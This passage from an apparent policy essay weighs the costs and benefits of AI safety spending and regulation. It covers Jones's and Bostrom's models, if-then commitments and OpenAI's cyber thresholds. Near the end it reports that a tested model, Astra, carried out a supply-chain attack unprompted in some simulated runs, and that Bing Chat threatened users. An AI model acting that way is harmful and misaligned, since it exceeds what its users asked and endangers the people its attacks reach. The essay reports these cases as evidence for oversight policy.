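| Changed assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
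| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP eliminates four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The period lasts 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Because all these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with random values, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. His headline result is that it was at least 1 percent of GDP a year in about 65 percent of the simulations. It was zero in 33 percent. When he allowed risks of up to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent.

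The higher figures are hard to reconcile with Jones's estimate of the benefits. In his main case, eliminating all the removable risk would be worth about 60 percent of one year's GDP, or 6 percent a year for ten years. Yet in the model, people spend 15.8 percent a year, or 158 percent of one year's GDP in total, to eliminate two thirds of that risk. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to count ten years of spending as though it cost only one year's consumption.

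If ten years of spending costs ten times as much, the first dollar in Jones's main case buys about 42 cents of benefit, so the best budget is zero. By a rough calculation, it would also be zero in most of the simulations behind the headline result, since none of them has a risk above 2 percent. The best budget would be 8.3 percent of GDP at a risk of 5 percent, and 15.8 percent at a risk of 10 percent.

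Spending 1 percent of GDP a year could still be justified if safety work is more effective than Jones assumes. Over ten years it would cost a tenth of a year's GDP, while eliminating a 1 percent risk would be worth about 1.2 years' GDP to Americans now alive. The spending would pay for itself if it removed at least a twelfth of the risk. It would remove about 3 percent of the risk under Jones's assumptions, which is too little, but about 27 percent with a k of $10 trillion, as in the earlier example. Nobody has the evidence to say which estimate is closer to the truth.

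At a skeptic's probabilities, the best budget in Jones's model is usually zero. If she puts p at 2 percent and q at 5 percent, she estimates the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent, and Jones notes that the best budget is zero at that level. In his model as written, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.24 percent, so the illustrative risk of 1 in 400, or 0.25 percent, would justify spending about 0.6 percent of GDP. With the cost corrected, the threshold rises to about 2.4 percent. Someone who puts q at 5 percent would then need a p of about 47 percent to justify any spending, and hardly any capability skeptic would accept a p that high.

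### Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley use a similar value of life but reach a much smaller sum for AI, because they price particular measures instead of looking for the best point on an assumed curve. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance that AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war will cause one at 17 percent over the next century, or about 1.85 percent over the next decade.

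Their proposals include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, stronger nuclear inspections and AI safety research. They expect the package to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since 5 billion deaths would be at least five ninths of the world's population, that reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

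Governments give less weight to benefits that arrive later. Shulman and Thornley assume that all the benefits arrive after ten years and discount them at 7 percent a year, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of this would go to Americans alive today. The package therefore passes the test without counting future generations or anyone outside the United States, where the measures would also save lives.

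The weak point is the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley call it a low bar and think 0.5 points is more likely, but they don't derive either figure from evidence about the individual measures. If the true figure were 0.05 points, the benefit would be $323 billion and the package could cost more than it was worth.

Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, which is so little of their package that a skeptic about AI could drop that spending and keep nearly everything else. But she may not need to, because on their figures the $10 billion is worth spending if it reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe over the decade by 1 in 65,000. If she puts that chance at 0.1 percent, the money has to remove only about 1.5 percent of the risk. Jones's 1 percent of GDP would cost about 300 times as much over the same ten years.

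### What people spend now

Coefficient Giving is the largest donor to AI safety. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025. For 2026, the grants database of its main AI fund listed $240.6 million so far but omitted a $160 million grant announced in July.

Other donors are growing quickly too. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, and the total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026. Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026, and the fund SFF between $20 million and $40 million. All these sums for 2026 come to roughly $700 million, though some of the money is only planned and the donors' figures may overlap. The total leaves out safety spending by governments and AI companies.

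Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres for AI, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about a thousand times the donors' total, and about the yearly cost of the $7.2 trillion budget if it were spread over ten years. So the world could raise that much money, although these companies expect to earn theirs back.

Whether current spending is far too low depends on whose estimate is right. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put 1 percent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year and called the right number "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That $310 billion is over 400 times what donors give. Shulman and Thornley's allowance for AI, which they want the government to pay, comes to at most $1 billion a year, not much more than donors already provide.

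### Other limits on the budget

Money spent on AI safety could instead reduce some other danger, and a government should spend it where it reduces the expected loss most. Pandemic prevention is a strong alternative because people have experience of pandemics. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad seem to happen about once a century. Reducing the annual chance of one by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures they propose would cost. A capability skeptic with a fixed budget could reasonably fund those measures first.

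More money also can't immediately produce more experienced researchers. Only a few thousand people work on risks from AI, so $310 billion a year would come to roughly $100 million per person. They could spend some of it on computing power, but much of the rest would go to higher salaries or weaker projects. Donors need experienced staff too. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grant teams, who would have to judge hundreds of times as many proposals. If spending too quickly doubled k from $10 trillion to $20 trillion, the best budget would fall from $7.2 trillion to $0.5 trillion, which is a reason to expand the field gradually.

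Some spending on safety may also make AI more capable. Gilson (2024) recounts that in June 2015 Sam Altman told a conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, then announced that he had just funded a venture for "AI safety research". The venture was OpenAI, whose ChatGPT did more than any other product to start the current AI race. If faster progress cancelled half of the risk reduction from safety spending, this would have the same effect as doubling k. If it cancelled more than about 51 percent, the best budget in the example would be zero.

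The source of the money can partly offset this. Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run most large AI systems, and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax would raise the cost of building powerful AI, but also the cost of using AI to read medical scans or design drugs.

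## The costs of regulating too early

If a tax on GPUs slowed the design of new drugs, the harm would not appear in any safety budget. Critics of early regulation think its largest harms are hidden ones like this, and that defenders of the asymmetric-stakes argument leave them out of C. If governments write rules for general AI before anyone knows how it will work, the critics expect people to wait longer for its benefits or never get them. They also expect the rules to fit technology that developers have already left behind, and compliance costs to ruin small companies while large ones absorb them. If no danger appears, they expect the public to ignore the next warning, even though it may be real.

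### Benefits delayed or lost

Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin wrote *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose donors include technology companies. They argue that governments that treat AI as dangerous until someone proves it safe will get slower growth and fewer useful products. They prefer an "innovation principle", under which governments let new technologies go ahead and add safeguards where needed, because they believe most innovations help society and pose modest, reversible risks. They are probably right about most innovations, but the asymmetric-stakes argument is about AI, which may be an exception.

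Some evidence supports Sunstein's point that precaution can cause deaths. After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan shut down its other reactors and burned more imported fuel, which raised the price of electricity by as much as 38 percent in some regions. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, compared regions to estimate how the higher prices affected health. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity, and more of them died in very cold weather. The 2019 working paper estimated that the higher prices caused 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014, slightly more than the 1,232 deaths it attributed to the accident, mostly from the evacuation. The estimate covered only 21 cities with 28 percent of the population. If the higher prices caused deaths at the same rate in the rest of the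 country, the national toll was about 4,600.

That estimate would be higher if it included deaths from burning more coal and gas, and lower if it accounted for any further accidents that the shutdown prevented. The government could have kept the reactors off and paid for old people's heating.

Nobody depends on general AI yet, so the harm from delaying it is more speculative. Suppose again that it would prevent a tenth of all deaths, and that q, the chance that it ends in extinction, is still 5 percent. A year's delay would then result in 6 million deaths that the system would have prevented, while building the system would cause 410 million deaths in expectation. The delay saves more lives than it loses if it removes at least 1.5 percent of the extinction risk. If general AI would have prevented every death, the delay must remove about 15 percent of that risk.

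The probability p drops out of this calculation because a general AI that never arrives neither cures nor kills anyone. A capability skeptic therefore can't reject a delay just because she thinks p is low. Her better argument is that a ban broad enough to stop general AI would probably also stop useful systems that fall short of it, and society would lose their benefits even if she is right about p.

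### How much risk faster growth could justify

Delay means lower incomes as well as lost lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked what chance of extinction people should accept in return for much faster growth. He found that the answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with γ (Nordhaus's a). When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, however rich people are. When γ is 2 or 3, welfare approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, and each doubling adds much less than the one before.

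In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of ending humanity. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth 10% ÷ 1% = 10 times what a person consumes in a year. The ratio is now roughly 6 for the average American, whose year of life is worth about $250,000 and who consumes about $40,000 a year. If γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 1, the ratio reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a 33 percent chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the target ratio falls to 5, below today's 6, so they should never start. Jones says that he made up both annual risks to illustrate the trade-off.

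His second model has a single chance of extinction, at the moment people adopt the AI. If they survive, consumption grows at 10 percent a year instead of 2. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that they should accept:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10%, and death rates fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
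| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The arithmetic is simple when γ is 2. In the model's units, a year of life is worth 6 today and would be worth 7 with unlimited consumption. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year and assumes that 1 percent of people die each year, so dividing 7 by 2 percent gives the value of a lifetime at the ceiling. From this he subtracts people's shortfall from the ceiling, which disappears sooner if the economy grows faster:

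Without AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 325

With AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7

Adopting AI is worthwhile if the chance of extinction is below 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9 percent, where 325 is the value of a lifetime without AI and 341.7 is the value with it. If AI also halves the death rate, the value with AI becomes 7 ÷ 0.015 − 1 ÷ 0.115, or about 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent. A longer life adds years worth 6 or 7 each, while growth can only raise the value of a year from 6 towards 7. Jones writes that deaths from disease and deaths from AI are "in the same units".

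If faster growth is the only benefit, a q of 5 percent is almost exactly at the limit when γ is 2 and well above it when γ is 3. If general AI would halve the death rate, the same q is far below the limit in both cases. The argument for accepting the risk therefore depends mainly on medical progress, and the amount of progress matters. If AI cut the death rate by only a tenth, the limit would be about 9.7 percent when γ is 2.

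Narrow AI might also produce those cures. In slides from August 2025, Jones asks whether developers could concentrate on narrow AI, for example in medical research. If narrow tools halved the death rate before general AI arrived, people would already be living longer, and the acceptable risk from general AI in his formula would fall from 29 percent to about 4.3 percent. People would then lose much less from restrictions on general AI, provided the restrictions left the medical tools alone.

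Jones treats a 10 percent chance that everyone will die as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and would accept less risk than his table allows. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but raises it above 90 percent if AI halves the death rate, since every later generation would live longer too.

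The model also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to allow for safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the pause results, and in the corrected version a pause is best in some cases.

### Bostrom's case for an early launch

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the danger from AI, so *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) surprised some readers. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive will die of something, and a superintelligence that served human interests might cure ageing.

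In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it increases life expectancy if the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. These figures are break-even points between launching now and never launching, and a patient who would accept a dangerous operation might still prefer to have it next year with a better surgeon.

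Bostrom therefore adds safety research that lowers the risk each year. Waiting exposes the average person to a chance of about 2.5 percent a year of dying before the launch, so another year is worthwhile only while research reduces the danger by roughly that much. If m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after it, and r the annual rate of safety progress, the best moment is when the risk has fallen to

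(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 19 percent. Someone who starts with a 5 percent risk should therefore launch at once, and someone who starts with 50 percent should wait about nine years. If research instead halves the risk each year, progress is fast enough that even the person starting at 5 percent should wait about seven months.

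Bostrom then adds complications, some of which favour patience. People who care less about years far in the future, or who value their first extra decade more than their hundredth, should usually wait longer. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a finished system to study. He advises "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning rapid development followed by a pause of months or a few years before full deployment. In a version of the analysis with safety tests, people do better by choosing the deployment date based on the results than by fixing it in advance. He concludes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

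The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, although Bostrom's earlier work stressed the importance of future generations. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of death, let alone one near 95 percent, for a chance to live a thousand years. He thinks building superintelligence should require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he is shocked that Bostrom does not discuss consent. A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* predicted that people would quote its surgery metaphor as a general argument for speed and forget the assumptions. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse counting only present people as the whole truth, but that this view may be part of a more plausible one and deserves study on its own.

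Häggström's point about future generations is awkward for defenders of preparation who count only people alive today in order to avoid the Pascalian problem of enormous futures. They must also count the sick and old people who would die during a long delay, and they can't bring back future generations to outweigh those deaths. If future people count fully, even a long delay may be worth a small reduction in risk, as Bostrom himself argued in 2003. Whether people would consent to a gamble on AI is a separate question, and their answers would differ. Jones and Bostrom point out that the poor have more to gain from the gamble than the rich, and Bostrom adds that the old and the sick have less time to wait.

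Nothing in these models counts against safety research. In Bostrom's analogy, patients die while they wait for an operation, so anything that makes the operation safer sooner saves lives by both reducing the risk and shortening the wait.

### Rules aimed at the wrong technology

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, doubted that regulators could make AI safer. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), he argued that bureaucratic rules can't capture the technical problems involved, and that a ban would be nearly impossible to verify. He wanted governments to pay for safer AI instead. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose the projects, much as the US National Institutes of Health chooses medical research, and would favour those that both advanced AI and made it safer. McGinnis therefore opposed restriction but strongly supported preparation, in a form that would also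 speed up AI.

The European Union's AI Act gives some support to the worry that early rules date quickly. The 2021 draft mainly sorted AI systems by their use. A program that screened job applicants counted as high-risk, for example, and a spam filter did not. This worked well enough when each system had one job, but a language model can do both of these jobs and thousands more. After ChatGPT's release, the EU added rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for developers of models trained using more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold may date quickly too, because developers have since found that a model often performs better if it spends more computing power on each answer, which training figures do not capture.

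Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The amendment postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, and it added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Companies that had prepared for the 2026 deadline had spent money earlier than necessary.

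The Act is only an indirect test of early rules for general AI, since the original draft dealt with systems already in use. Early rules can also miss the danger that worries people most. Druzin and colleagues complain that the Act still does not address extinction. It requires some systems to have a safe way to be switched off, but they doubt that this would work on an AI that had escaped human control.

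David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change its course easily but don't know enough about its effects to choose a better one. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. In 2005, for example, few people could have predicted how social media's recommendation algorithms would affect politics, and by 2020 billions of people were using them every day.

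The dilemma gives no general reason to regulate early or late. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct and continuing to look for signs that they need correcting, which is close to the reasoning behind option value. One approach is to write the law in general terms. The drafters of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI did this so that its principles could apply flexibly, as Druzin and colleagues note. Such principles are less likely to go out of date than a threshold defined by a number of calculations, but they give developers much less guidance.

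### Compliance costs and large companies

Some compliance costs are almost the same for a small company as for a large one. A study for the European Commission estimated that a company with no quality management system would spend between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up the kind the AI Act requires. That is roughly 10 to 17 percent of annual revenue for a start-up with €2 million in revenue, but less than 0.001 percent for a company with €100 billion.

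Estimates of the Act's total cost vary widely. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, which Castro directed, forecast that it would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS, a Brussels research institute that had worked on the Commission's study, replied that the forecast applied the costs to far too many systems and overlooked controls that companies already had. No one can settle the dispute with measurements yet, because the most expensive duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

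The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which limits what companies may do with personal data, took effect in May 2018. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. A week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, including Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17 percent. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a larger effect in Google's app store, where about a third of apps left and the number of new apps fell by half.

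Those results support the critics, although some of the lost apps may have misused people's data. But a privacy law applies to nearly every company with customers, whereas only a handful of companies can afford to train the most powerful AI. A rule that covers only models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations exempts almost every start-up. The risk to competition is greater if a government requires a licence for much smaller models, or lets the leading companies help write the conditions.

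### Trust spent on false alarms

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argues that false alarms about catastrophes can themselves be catastrophic because people act on them. The United States built up its nuclear arsenal around 1960 partly because of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist, and invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that nobody found. Pinker also fears that people who constantly hear about doom will give up. A 2015 survey in four countries by Melanie Randle and Richard Eckersley partly supports him. About half the respondents agreed that the future looked so grim that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they loved, but almost 80 percent agreed that people must change their way of life to create a better future.

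A well-known false alarm in public health began in February 1976, when a soldier died of swine flu at Fort Dix in New Jersey. Tests suggested that more than 200 others had caught it. The virus resembled the one that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Supporters made the asymmetric-stakes argument that it was better to have a vaccine without an epidemic than an epidemic without a vaccine.

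The epidemic never came. About 45 million Americans had received the vaccine by December, when the government stopped the programme because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all.

Preparing for a threat that never arrives can still be a reasonable bet. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme for the government, found that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from about 2 to 20 percent. A 2 percent chance of a pandemic half as deadly as that of 1918 would mean an expected loss of about 14,000 American lives. Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticised officials for deciding in March both to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone. Officials could have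 made the vaccine, stored it and watched for new outbreaks. By October nobody had found an outbreak outside Fort Dix, so a government that had waited would have wasted some vaccine, but the vaccine would not have paralysed anyone.

The affair's effect on later distrust of vaccines is hard to separate from that of other events, though many writers blame the affair. Tornado warnings provide better evidence that false alarms reduce trust. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed more people in places where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent.

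Bostrom describes two ways in which calling for an AI pause too early could make later action harder. Governments might pause, decide that the pause was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Or they might ignore the calls, nothing terrible might happen, and the people who gave the warning would lose credibility. Suppose a premature pause removes 1 percent of the risk but makes governments 20 percentage points less likely to act on a later warning, and acting on that warning would remove 10 percent. The lost trust then adds 2 percent to the risk, twice as much as the pause removed. Researchers can avoid much of this loss of trust by saying what they have found and how unsure they are. Few people will feel deceived if a laboratory tests a model and finds nothing wrong.

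### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to bring about large changes. Factories needed about forty years to get most of the benefit from electric motors because their owners had to rearrange buildings and ways of working. If AI spreads as slowly, people will have time to notice harms and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor think drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

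They object most to nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls and similar rules. They think it can't work for long, since knowledge spreads and training a given model becomes cheaper, and that it would leave society dependent on a few systems, so that a single flaw could affect everyone. They prefer resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. For example, they would rather improve the filters that catch fraudulent emails than try to make models refuse to write them, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. They also want governments to fund research on AI risks, collect reports of incidents and protect whistleblowers.

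Nearly all of these measures are preparation, and a defender of the asymmetric-stakes argument could accept every one. The disagreement is about the worst case. Resilience is useless after an extinction because nobody is left to recover. It could still make extinction less likely, because a rogue AI or a terrorist would find it harder to attack a society with secure computers and good defences against pandemics. Whether this would be enough depends on whether AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor forecast. Factory owners had to buy new machinery, whereas a software company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Hospitals and courts may still take decades to rely on AI, but an AI agent could attack a company's computers long before then.

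The harms that critics attribute to early regulation apply much less to research than to restriction. Studying whether models deceive their users doesn't delay a medicine, require a legal definition of general AI or impose paperwork on a start-up. The researchers might otherwise have worked on curing a disease, but their salaries already measure that loss fairly well. Testing falls between research and restriction. Voluntary tests do little harm, but a test that every company must pass before release can delay a useful product and may test for the wrong thing.

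### Late rules and lasting mistakes

Waiting for proof can also cause harm. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and several workers who made the additive soon died of lead poisoning. A committee appointed by the Surgeon General reported in 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban but asked for further research, which the government did not carry out. The United States did not completely remove lead from petrol for cars until 1996. When the last country stopped selling leaded petrol for cars in 2021, the United Nations Environment Programme estimated that the worldwide phase-out was preventing more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. Lead was a known poison, so the case for acting early was much stronger than it is for general AI. But the research the committee requested would have been cheap enough for even someone who doubted the danger to support.

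Failing to act on a warning can also lead to a harmful restriction later. In 2008 engineers at Tepco, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike the plant. Managers asked for more study and had not improved the defences when a wave of about 14 metres arrived three years later. Neidell and colleagues blame deaths on the shutdown that followed, but Japan might never have shut its reactors if Tepco had spent more on preparation.

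Defenders of early rules often say that a legislature can repeal a bad law, but nobody can reverse an extinction. Governments sometimes correct themselves quickly. President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the EU amended its AI Act before the main duties applied. Other measures last much longer. In 1973 the United States banned civilian aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of the noise. The rule limited speed rather than noise, so it also applied to quieter designs, and Trump did not order its repeal until 2025. Japan kept the legal option to restart its reactors after the Fukushima accident, but by the end of 2024 only 14 of the original 54 were running again.

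Evidence on government agencies is mixed too. Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of the 175 American federal agencies that existed in 1923 were still there fifty years later. David Lewis found that 62 percent of agencies founded after 1946 had closed by 1997. So repeal is common, but nobody who creates an agency or a ban can assume it will be repealed.

C should include the chance that a temporary measure becomes permanent. If a pause planned for one year has a 10 percent chance of lasting fifty, its expected length is 5.9 years. In the earlier example, where general AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a one-year pause had to remove about 1.5 percent of the risk to be worthwhile. With a 10 percent chance of lasting fifty years, it would have to remove nearly 9 percent. A legal expiry date can make a long extension less likely, because supporters have to win a new vote to keep the pause, but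 legislatures often renew such laws. Part of the USA Patriot Act that allowed the government to collect business records was due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress kept extending it until 2020.

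## Measures that take effect only if capabilities arrive

One way to limit the harm from an unnecessary restriction is to delay it until someone observes a dangerous capability. If the capability skeptics are right and the capability never appears, society has to do little more than run the tests. An expiry date also limits the harm, but it ends the restriction after a set number of years, whether or not AI has become more dangerous.

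### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule of this kind: if an AI model can do X, its developer must have safeguard Y in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, works through an example about chemical and biological weapons in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). It has four steps:

1. Set a capability threshold, or "tripwire". Karnofsky's is a model that could give a novice a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The novice might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.
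2. Test whether the model is near the tripwire.
3. If it is, require safeguards. Users must be unable to get the advice, even with "jailbreaks", which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Terrorists must also be unable to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can remove its refusals.
4. If the developer can't provide these safeguards, forbid it to release the model or even store it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development as its models approached the tripwire.

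In the most informative test, novices would try to make and release a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Nobody can run that test, so researchers might instead give volunteers similar laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe. In most tests, which are much cheaper, researchers ask the model questions about biology or chemistry. A model that answers badly would probably be a poor adviser on weapons, but a harder test is needed to tell whether a model that answers well would be a good one.

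Karnofsky offers the commitment as a compromise. People who think the capability will arrive soon can expect strong safeguards soon, and people who doubt it will ever arrive can expect that only tests will be required.

The savings can be large. Suppose that licensing AI developers would cost $1 trillion over ten years, including the value of delayed products, and would remove 3 percent of the risk. With q and L as in the illustrative calculation, licensing breaks even only if p is about 8 percent. Now suppose that a government spends $5 billion on tests and requires licences only if the tests show that general AI is close. For someone who puts p at 1 percent, the expected cost falls from $1 trillion to

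$5 billion + (1% × $1 trillion) = $15 billion,

while the expected benefit is $123 billion. The break-even probability falls to about 0.04 percent. This assumes that the tests are always right and that licensing works just as well if it starts late.

### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds for cyberattacks. A model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

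In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. On 7 August, according to Reuters, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra its first Critical model. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

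OpenAI therefore followed all four steps, but it also wrote the threshold and decided whether the safeguards were good enough. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that no established mechanism exists for checking such decisions before a release. The UK's AI Security Institute did test Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. The Next Web reports that in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, without being asked to. Limiting who may use a model does little to prevent attacks that its users don't request.

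The cyber safeguards took effect without anyone having to agree that Astra was general AI. Skeptics therefore can't assume that preparation will require only tests, because a model may cross a threshold for one dangerous skill long before it can do nearly all cognitive work. But these safeguards also protect against cyberattacks, a danger that skeptics such as Newport and Marcus acknowledge.

OpenAI also acted in August before it was sure. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did the same in 2025, adding safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A company that waited for proof of this risk might not get it until someone used its model in an attack.

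### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the choice between early and late action the "evidence dilemma", which resembles the Collingridge dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

Much of the recent debate has been about how much evidence to require. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Governor Gavin Newsom of California gave a similar reason that year for vetoing SB 1047, an AI safety bill. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that governments that wait for this evidence may never get it, because the companies that have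 it often benefit from withholding it.

In February 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, so other researchers could learn little from it. Lawyers warn companies against recording dangers in writing, since an opponent may use an engineer's email in court. A company that must keep records and show them to regulators has less freedom to follow that advice.

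Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on packets is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, because process rules produce evidence. They list 15 such measures, including registration of powerful models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. As of February 2025, the United States had fully adopted only one of them, a government institute for studying AI.

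One objection is that this information could lead to stricter regulation later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if lawmakers found it persuasive, which is what supporters of evidence-based policy say they want. They are less convincing when they call the harm of requiring too much paperwork "practically negligible". That may be true of registering a few very large models, but a small company could struggle to pay for an outside risk assessment.

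The two sides are closer than they sound. By July 2025, leading advocates of evidence-based policy were also asking governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers from legal action. They recommended if-then rules too, so that people who disagree about when evidence will appear can agree on what to do if it does.

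### Measures ranked by their cost to a skeptic

A skeptic will care most about what each measure costs if general AI never comes. The table ranks seven measures by that cost over ten years. The costs and effects are invented, apart from those of the research programme, which come from the illustrative calculation, as do q and L:

| Measure | Cost if general AI never comes | Share of the risk removed | Break-even p |
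|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | $0.1 billion | 0.02% | 0.12% |
| Incident reporting | $0.5 billion | 0.05% | 0.24% |
| Testing | $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Independent audits | $10 billion | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Safety research | $100 billion | 1% | 2.4% |
| Licensing | $1 trillion | 3% | 8.1% |
| One-year pause | $3 trillion | 5% | 21% |

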